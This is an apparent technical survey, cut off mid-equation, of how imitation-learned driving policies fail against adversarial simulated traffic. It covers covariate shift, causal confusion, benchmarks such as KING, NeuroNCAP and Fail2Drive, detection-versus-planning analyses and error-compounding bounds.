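# How driving policies trained by imitation fail in adversarial traffic

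## How driving policies are trained by imitation and tested with adversarial traffic

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving system that turns observations of the road into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can write one as a set of rules, or they can train a neural network to copy the recorded driving of an expert, either a human or a rule-based program. The network can learn from these recordings without trial and error on the road, but it can fail in situations they lack. Researchers look for those situations with adversarial traffic, which consists of simulated road users whose motion is chosen, within limits on plausibility, to make the vehicle under test (the ego vehicle) fail. In such tests, policies trained by imitation show similar failures across different designs. They do not recover after drifting into unfamiliar states, stay stopped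 on a clear road, rely too heavily on the vehicle ahead, and react late or wrongly to cut-ins and pedestrians.

### Behavior cloning

The simplest form of imitation is behavior cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning applied to driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write its objective as

θ* = arg min over θ of Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

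Here oᵢ is a recorded observation, cᵢ is a navigation command such as "take the next right", and aᵢ is the action the expert took at that moment. The policy π, with parameters θ, produces an action from the same observation and command, and the loss ℓ measures the gap between the two actions, usually as a squared or absolute difference. Training adjusts θ to minimize the sum, and therefore the average loss over all recorded pairs.

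This formula has no term for collisions. The average also weights every recorded moment equally, and most moments are uneventful, so the few seconds in which an expert brakes hard for a pedestrian barely change it. Codevilla and colleagues warned that common behaviors can dominate the objective so much that adding data makes the policy worse.

In their study, the policy received one camera image and the ego vehicle's speed, and it output direct control commands. Many later policies output a short plan instead. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) uses two policies that take in a goal location and a picture of the surroundings and output four future positions, called waypoints, which a separate controller converts into throttle and steering. One policy gets its picture from a camera and a lidar, a laser range sensor. The other is a privileged planner, which gets the true positions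 of road users from the simulator, drawn on a grid seen from above. Experts in simulation usually have such privileged information too, so a policy that drives from camera images often imitates an expert that had more information than it does.

### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop evaluation compares the policy's output with a recording. The output doesn't affect the next input, which is always the next recorded frame. In closed-loop evaluation, the simulator executes the output and moves the ego vehicle, and the next input shows the road from the vehicle's new position. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that closed-loop tests require more resources and, for safety reasons, are limited to simulation.

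A low prediction error on recorded driving does not show that a policy can drive. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a varied set of steering networks, measured their error on recordings and then let them drive in simulation. Networks with identical error could differ dramatically in how well they drove, partly because an average does not reflect the order of the mistakes. Suppose one policy alternates between steering a degree too far left and a degree too far right, while another always steers a degree too far left. Their errors have the same average size, but the first policy only makes the car wobble slightly, while the second makes it crash.

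Newer networks have not removed the problem. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven policies and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error, the distance between planned and recorded positions, and closed-loop driving score. A negative correlation is expected, since less error should go with better driving, but with only seven policies one this weak could easily be due to chance. UniAD, a camera-based planner, had the smallest displacement error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score. Open-loop scores that also check each plan for collisions, road edges and progress correlated much more strongly with driving score, at 0.90 across eight policies.

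A model can do well even on this better kind of score and still be unable to turn reliably at junctions. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on such turns. On recorded frames from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a single moment, four models produced an acceptable plan for 86–95 percent of turns. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six models in the study passed 36 percent on average. NAVSIM's frames all lie on or near the path a human driver took, so a model's mistakes never lead it into a harder situation. Difficult traffic does not explain the gap, because only about a tenth of the failed turns ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle.

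Closed-loop results depend on the controller that follows the plan as well as on the policy. When Gao and colleagues swapped the controller on one benchmark, their policy passed half as many turns.

### The two sources of covariate shift

Covariate shift is a difference between the states a policy encounters while driving and the states in its training data. It can come from the policy's own errors or from the behavior of other traffic.

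A small steering mistake puts the ego vehicle slightly off the expert's line, where the view is slightly unfamiliar and another mistake is more likely. The car drifts into states that the expert rarely or never visited, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates a theorem that bounds these errors. If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step, the expected number of disagreements over T steps can grow as large as T²ε. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, it would be Tε. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any step and can cause mistakes at all the steps after it. With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, which is twenty seconds at ten decisions per second, the upper bound is 40 mistakes instead of 0.2.

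That is a worst case, and Spencer and colleagues point out that practitioners have often found behavior cloning effective. Gao and colleagues measured a milder version of the effect. When they placed one model at the human driver's recorded positions inside junctions, its plan went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3 percent of frames. When the model drove on from its own positions, its plan did so on 12 percent of frames.

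Other road users can create unfamiliar states without any mistake by the policy. A van may pull out at an angle or a speed that no van in the recordings ever had. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, make the separation exact for robots in general. They write eₓ for the difference between the robot's current state and a state in the training data, and e_y for the same difference in its environment, including other agents. To a first approximation, the robot's deviation then changes at the rate

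deₓ/dt = A₁eₓ + A₂e_y

The matrix A₁ describes how an existing deviation grows or shrinks under the policy. A₂ describes how strongly a change in the environment alters the robot's motion through the policy's actions. Even when the ego vehicle is exactly where the expert was (eₓ = 0), the term A₂e_y can move it away once the traffic is unfamiliar. The vehicle sometimes has to leave the expert's line, for example to dodge a van, but no recorded pair shows what the policy should do there. Mehta and colleagues can limit the drift by assuming that e_y stays small, meaning that the environment resembles the one in training. This assumption fails in adversarial traffic, which is designed to differ from the training environment.

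In a real crash, the two sources soon mix. If a policy brakes too late for an unusual cut-in, its own error has helped cause the situation it faces a second later, so anyone analyzing the crash has to establish which deviation came first.

### Shortcuts and causal confusion

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the expert's action in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. If every construction site in the recordings has a row of cones, and the expert always changes lane there, a network can match the expert by reacting to cones, whether or not they block the lane. Its error on similar recordings stays low, and the fault appears only when someone removes or moves the cones.

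Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on an input that correlates with the expert's action but doesn't cause it. An expert who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a policy that receives the previous action can predict the next one well while ignoring the red light that caused both. Codevilla and colleagues (2019) argue that recordings alone cannot separate such correlations from true causes. Spencer and colleagues argue instead that much of what is called causal confusion is covariate shift, made worse by limited data or too restrictive a model.

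### Kinds of test

The easiest ways to simulate traffic make weak tests. Ransiek, Reis and colleagues (2024) review the options in *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation*. Replayed vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, so the scene becomes unrealistic once the ego vehicle departs from the recording. Rule-based vehicles react, but they tend to be too accommodating and often stop to avoid a collision. Tests meant to expose failures therefore optimize the traffic against a policy, fix a set of hard scenarios in advance, or edit a scene one element at a time.

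KING, which works with the open-source driving simulator CARLA, is an example of optimized traffic. Starting from an ordinary scene, the program simulates the traffic with the policy driving, computes how close the nearest other vehicle came to the ego vehicle, adjusts the other vehicles' steering and acceleration to bring them closer, and repeats. The ego vehicle can react in every round. Two penalty terms discourage the adversaries from hitting one another or leaving the road, and the search succeeds once the ego vehicle collides. Because the search fits each scene to one policy, it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to script. For the same reason, the collision counts of two policies come from different scenes and cannot be compared directly. The counts also do not estimate how often such crashes would happen on real roads. Hanselmann and colleagues note that some of their scenes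 are unlikely to be common in daily traffic.

A fixed set of scenarios lacks that fit, but it makes results comparable. Bench2Drive, now the usual closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, has 220 short routes, each built around one difficult situation. NavSafe-∞, which *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) uses, has 280 safety-relevant events from real driving logs in 28 categories. A fixed set can also include adversarial traffic. In a quarter of the scenarios in HUGSIM, one of the benchmarks from which Gao and colleagues drew their turns, an inserted vehicle steers to collide with the ego vehicle. A replay of the recorded human drive, which cannot react, scores 0.88 on HUGSIM without inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them, so driving well in these scenes requires reacting to the inserted vehicles.

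Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) argue in *Fail2Drive* that policies for CARLA usually train on the same fixed scenarios they are later tested on, so a good score may reflect memorization.

Controlled edits change one element of a scene, such as the angle of a parked car, and hold everything else constant. If the policy's plan was safe before the edit and leads to a collision after it, the edit caused the collision. Because someone has to guess what to edit, this method is much better for explaining known failures than for discovering unknown ones.

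### Why scenarios must be solvable

A collision counts against a policy only if the ego vehicle could have avoided it. Without a check for this, a search program that maximizes collisions can produce unavoidable ones, such as a truck swerving across the ego vehicle's path from two metres away, and we learn nothing about the policy from such a crash. A scenario is solvable when some reference driver or feasible trajectory avoids the collision. To build training data, Hanselmann and colleagues keep only the scenes in which a privileged rule-based expert finds a safe alternative, and *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) likewise has an expert drive against each adversarial trajectory. *RiskStage* (2026) searches directly for an evasive response that begins between the adversary's launch and the first collision, stays on the road, and avoids the surrounding traffic as well as the adversary. *SaFeR*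 (2026) uses a learned estimate of the region in which escape remains possible.

A scenario is solvable if the expert completes it without crashing, but a crash does not prove it unsolvable, because the expert's rules may be too limited to handle it. The expert also has privileged information, such as the position of a pedestrian behind a parked van, which the simulator can provide before any camera could show it. A policy that works from images may therefore be unable to solve a scenario that the expert solves.

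### CARLA, PlanT 2.0 and Fail2Drive

Much of the diagnostic work uses the CARLA simulator, because it lets researchers stage and vary events that would be dangerous or extremely rare on real roads. Its camera images are only roughly realistic and its standard scenarios reuse a small set of objects, so a policy that fails in CARLA will not necessarily fail in a real car.

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built a policy whose inputs are easy to edit. PlanT 2.0 is a privileged planner trained on about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that can solve all the scenarios in the current CARLA test suite. Its input is a list of objects, each with a class, a bounding box and a speed, plus a coarse map of the road. The classes are vehicles, emergency vehicles, pedestrians, static obstacles, stop signs and traffic lights. The planner outputs path points,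 which determine the steering, and waypoints for the next two seconds, which determine the speed.

Moving a traffic cone in an object list only requires changing a few numbers, which is easier than editing a camera image convincingly. Gerstenecker and colleagues could therefore shift an obstacle, delete a sign or rotate the ego vehicle and see the planner's new plan. Because the planner receives true positions, a failure to detect an object in an image cannot explain a bad plan. The planner also drives well, scoring 92.4 on Bench2Drive against 97.0 for PDM-Lite, so the edits do not merely expose a weak model. However, many of the edits test one predicted plan instead of a whole drive, and the training input omits fences and stationary pedestrians.

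Fail2Drive, by the same three researchers, tests policies on complete drives. Its 200 routes average 219 metres in length and form 100 pairs. The routes in each pair have the same location and surrounding traffic but differ in one targeted change, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian or a construction site losing its warning sign. The 17 classes of change include harmless objects that require no reaction, unfamiliar obstacles that the ego vehicle must drive around or stop for, and situations that require behavior rarely found in the training data, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned policies (PlanT 2.0 and six that drive from sensor data) with three random seeds each. To check that the new scenarios were solvable, they extended PDM-Lite to handle them, and it succeeded on 95.3 percent of the changed routes.

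The route pairs test different things. When an animal replaces a pedestrian, the ego vehicle must yield on both routes, so the difference in score reflects the animal's unfamiliar appearance. When the road is fully blocked, the unchanged route has no obstacle, so the difference reflects both the obstacle's novelty and the difficulty of stopping for any obstacle.

Scoring follows Bench2Drive. The driving score of a route is the percentage of it that the ego vehicle completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, and the benchmark reports the average over routes. Wang and colleagues list factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A completed route with one vehicle collision therefore earns 60 points, and with a red-light violation on top, 42. The success rate is the share of routes completed without any infraction.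 Fail2Drive combines the two in their harmonic mean,

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

which stays close to the lower value. A policy that finishes every route but hits one vehicle on each has a driving score of 60, a success rate of zero and a harmonic mean of zero.

Fail2Drive reports each drop as a percentage of the score on the unchanged routes. The success rate of TransFuser++, a policy that uses camera and lidar, falls from 78.5 to 61.1 percent, a difference of 17 points that is reported as a 22 percent drop. Benchmarks also differ in how they score slow driving. One common CARLA protocol multiplies the driving score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction. Bench2Drive instead counts slowness in a separate efficiency measure, so a policy that hesitates without cause can still keep a high driving score.

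## Which collisions adversarial traffic causes, and whether the policy had detected the threat

A collision lowers a policy's driving score, but the score doesn't show how the collision happened. Researchers can investigate this by sorting collisions by the other vehicle's movement, or by checking whether the policy had detected that vehicle before hitting it. KING produced an early catalogue of collisions in 2022, and researchers have since checked detection in planners that drive from camera images.

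### The collisions that KING produced

Hanselmann and colleagues attacked two policies that had learned to imitate a rule-based expert in ordinary CARLA traffic. AIM-BEV is a privileged planner, and TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++, uses a camera and lidar.

The first test used the same 82 hand-made scenarios for both policies. These were short routes through junctions, in traffic as dense as CARLA allows, with several vehicles entering the junction at once. Each policy collided on about 17.5 percent of the routes, and the expert on 3.7 percent.

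The attacks used 80 routes from four other towns, with 20 seconds of driving simulated on each. With four adversaries per scene, the search produced collisions in about 80 percent of scenes for both policies (63 of 80 for AIM-BEV).

The 80 percent is the share of ordinary scenes that the search could turn into a crash by changing how other vehicles drive. The search had three minutes of computing time per route, enough to simulate a scene with four adversaries almost 90 times, and it needed to find only one collision. The figure therefore does not mean that adversarial traffic is four or five times as dangerous as the hand-made scenarios.

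The expert could not avoid some of those crashes. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for KING* that the expert avoided a collision in 76 percent of the scenes in which AIM-BEV had collided. Of the 80 scenes, about 48 therefore ended in a collision that the expert could avoid, about 15 (roughly 20 percent) in one that it could not, and 17 in no collision.

The expert's privileged information includes object positions and the exact throttle and steering of every vehicle within 30 metres. The expert assumes that throttle and steering stay constant, predicts motion one second ahead on open road and four seconds ahead in junctions, and brakes if another vehicle's predicted outline overlaps its own. Neither policy receives the other vehicles' current throttle and steering, which can indicate a turn or a stop before a vehicle has visibly changed course.

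The adversaries also repeat fixed paths while the expert drives, so a driver can avoid a collision by reaching the meeting point earlier or later, without reacting to anything. Further training on ordinary traffic alone cut AIM-BEV's collision rate on held-out KING scenes from 100 to 57 percent, so this probably happened often.

The share of solvable scenes varies widely between attack methods. In *SaFeR*'s experiments, a learned reference planner solved between 31 and 87 percent of the scenarios, depending on which of five methods had generated them. These figures are not directly comparable with KING's, because the reference drivers and the traffic differ, but both show that most of the collisions in a raw count can be ones that the reference driver could not avoid either.

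Hanselmann and colleagues sorted the avoidable collisions into six clusters with k-means, an algorithm that divides data points into a set number of groups by similarity.

| Cluster | Example with AIM-BEV |
|---|---|
| Cut-ins, and rear-end collisions caused by the ego vehicle | It hits a slow vehicle while taking a turn |
| Head-on collisions | It turns too wide and hits a vehicle slightly off its lane centre |
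| Merges | It merges unsafely in a roundabout |
| Side collisions with oncoming traffic | It leaves too little room to the side while turning |
| Junctions: the ego vehicle hits another vehicle's side | It does not brake when crossing traffic fails to yield |
| Junctions: another vehicle hits the ego vehicle's side | It drives on when it is not safe to do so |

The clusters in the first two rows were the most common, but no cluster dominated. The list has no collisions involving pedestrians or traffic lights because KING's scenes contain neither. The objective doesn't keep adversaries in their own lanes, and some drifted into opposing lanes, which may have raised the number of head-on collisions.

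Both policies failed in similar ways. TransFuser, for example, did not slow down for a vehicle that had stopped inside a junction. Hanselmann and colleagues observe that it relies on other vehicles keeping to their lane centres and stopping where they should, as CARLA's ordinary traffic nearly always does. They conclude that the training data contained too little of any other behavior. The two policies use different sensors, which supports that explanation. But both take input from a single moment and produce their waypoints with the same kind of network, so a shared design flaw could also explain the similar failures.

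AIM-BEV crashed about as often as TransFuser. Faulty detection cannot have caused AIM-BEV's collisions, because it is given the true positions of other vehicles, as PlanT 2.0 is. Missing information could still have contributed to them. AIM-BEV's grid does not extend behind the car, which makes merging especially difficult, and a single frame does not show how fast another vehicle is moving.

### Detection in photorealistic tests

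A policy that drives from images may crash because it never detected the other vehicle. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) introduced a closed-loop test for such policies. As the ego vehicle moves, a neural network trained on recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, renders what its cameras would show. The test removes the other moving traffic and inserts one vehicle, placed so that the two will collide in about four seconds if the ego vehicle holds its speed and steering.

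The inserted vehicle stands in the ego vehicle's lane (stationary), drifts into that lane from the opposite direction (frontal), or crosses from the side. It follows a fixed path and does not react. Each run varies its position, direction and speed slightly. The scenarios are the same for every planner. The renderer cannot handle objects that change shape, so there are no pedestrians. Each run receives a score:

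score = 5 if there is no collision, otherwise 4 × max(0, 1 − v / v_ref)

Here v is the impact speed and v_ref is the impact speed if the ego vehicle does nothing.

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) used this test to check whether two camera-based planners, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, had detected the vehicles they hit. Both planners detect other road users as an intermediate step, generate several candidate trajectories and choose one. The researchers counted the inserted vehicle as detected if the planner's own detections included it for at least half the time it was between 5 and 35 metres away.

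By this measure, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 percent of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8 percent. Seyam and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is planning. Their breakdown for DiffusionDrive gives each outcome as a percentage of runs:

| Threat | Detected, crashed | Detected, safe | Missed, crashed | Missed, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8 | 82.9 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
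| Frontal | 52.5 | 41.7 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Side | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All runs | 27.8 | 65.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |

DiffusionDrive handled most stationary vehicles but crashed in more than half of the frontal runs. It also crashed in half of the side runs, even though it detected the vehicle in all of them. Every collision with a vehicle it had not detected was frontal.

### What the detection figures show

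DiffusionDrive detected the vehicle in 95.9 percent of crashes, but also in 92 percent of safe runs and about 93 percent of all runs. If crashes were unrelated to detection, the share among crashes would still be about 93 percent, so the 95.9 percent is weaker evidence than it seems.

Overall, DiffusionDrive crashed in 30 percent of the runs in which it detected the vehicle and 17 percent of those in which it did not. The rate was lower for misses because most of them occurred in stationary scenes, where crashes were rare. Safe driving may have caused some of these misses, because a car that stops early stays far from the obstacle, where detection is harder. In frontal runs, DiffusionDrive crashed in 56 percent of runs with a detected vehicle and 79 percent of runs with a missed one, though the 79 percent figure comes from few runs. The side scenes had no misses, so the two rates cannot be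 compared there.

The table does show that detecting the vehicle in every run could have prevented only about 4 percent of DiffusionDrive's collisions. The policy crashed in 29.0 percent of all runs, and only 1.2 percentage points of that came from runs in which it missed the vehicle.

That limit depends on what counts as a detection. If an oncoming car closes in at 20 metres per second, the gap shrinks from 35 to 5 metres in 1.5 seconds. A planner that first detects the car halfway through that time has 0.75 seconds left before the gap reaches 5 metres, yet the car still counts as detected under the 50 percent rule.

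However, late detection does not seem to be the usual problem. When Seyam and colleagues required detection 70 percent of the time, the share of collisions with a detected vehicle fell only to 89.3 percent for DiffusionDrive and 92.5 percent for SparseDrive. Beyond 15 metres, both planners still detected the vehicle 84 percent of the time.

### Detecting a vehicle and forecasting its motion

A planner can locate a vehicle correctly and still mispredict where it will go. Ljungbergh and colleagues measured the accuracy of current and forecast positions for two other camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, counting a position as correct if it overlapped the real vehicle or lay within two metres of it. In side scenes, with the vehicle 15 to 25 metres away, UniAD's estimate of the vehicle's current position was correct 96 percent of the time. Its forecasts were correct 95 percent of the time at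 two seconds ahead, but only 63 percent at three. VAD's accuracy dropped similarly for oncoming vehicles 5 to 15 metres away, from 96 percent to 65 percent at three seconds.

Seyam and colleagues did not report forecasts for DiffusionDrive or SparseDrive, so their "planning failure" covers any error after detection. The planner may forecast the detected vehicle's path wrongly, or forecast it correctly but plan a trajectory that crosses it. It may also generate a safe trajectory but choose a different one, or choose a safe one that the controller follows badly.

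Two experiments with UniAD help to separate these possibilities. Ljungbergh and colleagues wrote a simple rule that drives straight ahead at constant speed and brakes when UniAD's detections show an object less than two seconds away in a corridor ahead. In stationary scenes, this rule collided in 9.6 percent of runs, while the plans taken directly from UniAD's network collided in 87.8 percent. The detections were evidently good enough to avoid most of these collisions, and a parked vehicle needs no forecast, so this is a planning failure in the narrow sense. But in frontal and side scenes, the rule collided in every run.

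*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares UniAD's plans with UniAD's forecasts of other vehicles' paths. About 80 percent of the NeuroNCAP plans that would have brought the ego vehicle within a metre of another vehicle already conflicted with a forecast. In those cases UniAD had a usable forecast but did not plan around it. The other 20 percent include cases where UniAD missed the other vehicle and cases where it forecast the vehicle's path wrongly.

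They then made the car brake to a stop whenever the conflict between plan and forecast passed a threshold. UniAD's collision rate fell from 36.6 to 1.4 percent in stationary scenes and from 70.0 to 16.8 percent in side scenes, but only from 85.2 to 81.6 percent in frontal scenes. When a small network triggered the same braking from UniAD's internal features, the frontal rate fell to 43.6 percent. An earlier stop could have prevented many of the frontal crashes, but UniAD's explicit forecasts did not trigger it in time.

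This test does not penalize false alarms, because stopping early for no good reason also prevents the collision. The results therefore overstate how useful the forecasts would be as warnings on a normal road. Still, the results suggest that UniAD mostly failed to act on adequate forecasts in stationary and side scenes, while poor or late forecasts contributed to the frontal crashes. It is unknown whether this also holds for DiffusionDrive. The question matters more for that model because most of its crashes were frontal or side collisions.

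Missed objects account for a larger share of predicted collisions in ordinary traffic. Xiong and colleagues tested four planners on recorded nuScenes driving and found that 11 to 21 percent of their colliding plans involved an object the planner had not detected. For SparseDrive the share was 13 percent, compared with about 4 percent of its collisions in NeuroNCAP. The two figures measure different things, because the recorded scenes contain many kinds of object and Xiong and colleagues counted any approach within a metre as a collision. Still, a test with one clearly visible vehicle is likely to understate how often detection fails.

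The term "planning failure" also doesn't explain why the planner chose a bad path. Seyam and colleagues attribute the failures to the rarity of dangerous encounters in driving logs, and Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute UniAD's failures to covariate shift. Retraining only the planning layers of DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive roughly halved their collision rates, which is consistent with both explanations. But a planner that had learned a shortcut, such as assuming that oncoming cars always stay in their lane, would produce the same results.

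### Attack types against each planner

NeuroNCAP tests three hand-picked threats, so it cannot show which other attacks a planner is vulnerable to. Seyam and colleagues searched for attacks against each planner. Rendering new camera images at every step would have been too slow, so they built a stand-in from the planner's planning layers and gave it the true object positions. They varied one vehicle's acceleration and steering, and tried to spread the attacks over different approach angles and timings.

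They kept one attack per scene, the one that came closest to the ego vehicle, and discarded attacks that left it no escape path. An escape path had to stay at least four metres from the attacker after a one-second reaction time. The program that searched for these paths had the attacker's complete future path, which is even more information than KING's expert had.

Of the 50 remaining attacks against DiffusionDrive, most were cut-ins and almost none were head-on approaches. The 50 against SparseDrive included cut-ins, head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front. Seyam and colleagues interpret the concentration on cut-ins as a weakness specific to DiffusionDrive, because the same search produced a wider range of attacks against SparseDrive. Each planner also improved more when retrained on attacks against itself than on attacks against the other, so the attacks are at least partly specific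 to each planner.

How often the search produced each type of attack does not show which types a policy handles worst. DiffusionDrive crashed in 57 percent of NeuroNCAP's frontal runs, although the search produced almost no head-on attacks against it. The search produced more head-on attacks against SparseDrive, which had the better frontal score, 3.69 to DiffusionDrive's 3.22. An attack type may be rare only because another type came closer to the ego vehicle in the same scene.

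The stand-ins are also imperfect. On ordinary nuScenes recordings, they missed almost half of the collisions that the real planners' plans would have caused. When the researchers rendered the attacks as video and showed it to the real planners, SparseDrive's plans collided with the attacker in 32 of 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive's in 26 of 50, so about half of the attacks in DiffusionDrive's distribution did not make the real planner collide.

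### Two collision rates for SparseDrive

Seyam and colleagues report a collision rate of 28.0 percent for SparseDrive on NeuroNCAP before any retraining. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reports 52.7 percent for the original SparseDrive on the same benchmark. Both figures weight the three threat types equally. The second comes from 2,000 runs, so chance in those runs cannot explain the gap of almost 25 percentage points.

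Stationary scenes account for at least two-thirds of the overall gap. Theocharous and colleagues found collision rates of 56.3 percent for stationary threats, 69.0 percent for frontal threats and 32.8 percent for side threats. Seyam and colleagues do not list SparseDrive's collision rates by threat, but they give an average stationary score of 4.935 out of 5. Since a collision lowers a run's score by at least one point, SparseDrive can have collided in at most 6.5 percent of their stationary runs.

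Both groups probably used the same SparseDrive network, since both measured an average displacement error of 0.61 metres on nuScenes. The simulator also seems to have worked similarly across studies, at least for UniAD. UniAD's collision rate was 66.7 percent in the tests by Theocharous and colleagues, 68.7 percent in the original NeuroNCAP study and 63.9 percent in the rerun by Xiong and colleagues. This suggests that the SparseDrive results differ because of how each group ran the model in closed loop.

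One possible explanation is that SparseDrive normally lowers the scores of generated trajectories that conflict with its forecasts. Seyam and colleagues left the released inference procedure unchanged, which implies that this step was active. Theocharous and colleagues do not say whether it was active in their runs.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested a comparable step in two other planners, using a separate program to move planned positions away from predicted obstacles. It lowered UniAD's collision rate by 20 points and VAD's by 42. The reductions were largest in stationary scenes, at 53 and 68 points, and SparseDrive's gap follows the same pattern. The scoring step is therefore a plausible explanation, but neither group gives a reason for the gap, and no published setting confirms one.

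Missed detections do not explain the higher collision rate. In tests by Theocharous and colleagues, SparseDrive detected the inserted vehicle 93.5 percent of the time at 5 to 35 metres but still crashed in more than half of the runs.

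## Failure to recover from states absent from the demonstrations

Ljungbergh and colleagues blamed covariate shift for UniAD's crashes into vehicles it had detected. If they are right, the planner had reached states that no expert had driven through, so its training data contained no examples of how to recover from them. The harm from such states depends on how often a policy enters them and how long it takes to return to states the demonstrations cover.

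### How small errors compound

A simple model shows where the square of T in the T²ε bound comes from and how much recovery changes it. Suppose that a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar states, and that it never recovers from its first mistake. Step t is bad if at least one mistake has happened by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t, or about εt as long as εt is small. Adding this up over T steps gives

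expected bad steps ≈ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2

If the policy recovers immediately, each mistake spoils only one step, and the expected number is εT.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 80 (eight seconds at ten decisions per second), a policy that never recovers from a mistake has about 3.2 bad steps per drive on average, compared with 0.08 for one that recovers immediately. The bad steps are concentrated in about 8 percent of drives, where on average about half the steps are bad. The other 92 percent contain no mistakes. A policy that needs five steps to recover from each mistake would have about 0.4 bad steps per drive, so even slow recovery prevents most of the bad steps.

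The T²ε bound itself goes back to a 2010 proof by Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it in terms of cost:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a drive, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and π* is the expert. The rate ε measures disagreement only in states that the expert visits. For some problems the extra cost grows with T², so no better bound holds in general. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. Its expected number of mistakes is T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2, or about 3.1 with the numbers above. The same formula applies to a process in which every second mistake cancels the one before it, so accidental recovery barely helps when mistakes are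 rare.

### How DAgger changes the bound

Behavior cloning measures ε in the expert's states, but the policy has to drive in its own. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to close this gap. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recorded drives.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
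4. Add the labelled states to the existing data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions itself, because a poor policy would otherwise collect many states that a better one never reaches. After enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

The error ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy on the states collected over all rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly with T. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

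The guarantee therefore requires an expert that can label any state the policy reaches, a policy class that can copy the expert in those states, and an environment where mistakes are reversible. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not normally have.

### When cloning does better or worse than the quadratic bound

The quadratic bound takes ε as given, so it does not show how quickly more data would reduce it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed whole drives instead of single steps. They studied behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, which trains the policy to give the expert's recorded actions as high a probability as possible. With n demonstrated drives, the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a drive then falls in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the length of the drive. One departure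 can cost at most the whole drive, so the expected loss grows linearly with T, even for a policy that never recovers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss relative to the expert is at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T.

For this result, Foster and colleagues assume that the set of possible policies contains the expert, that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert is deterministic. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the drive's length. When the assumptions hold, no interactive method, including DAgger, can guarantee a better result across all problems.

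To test the prediction, Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy experts of the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. The performance gap between network and expert did not grow with the length of the task in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert.

Driving often violates these assumptions. No camera-based policy can fully match a privileged expert that acts on information missing from the images. If the best available policy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε₀, the standard bound for behavior cloning contains a term RTε₀. This term is quadratic in T when R equals T, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

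Both the quadratic bound and the result of Foster and colleagues treat an action as either right or wrong. A steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so by that measure a policy counts as wrong at almost every step, even if its average deviation is tiny. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore studied how small deviations grow. They proved that in some systems the execution error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if disturbances die out both without control and under the expert's control. In their main theorem, the error grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, or about 50 over 80 steps, until it reaches a ceiling.

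A simplified example shows why. Let x be the deviation from the expert's path and u the policy's correction, with

x at the next step = ξρx + u

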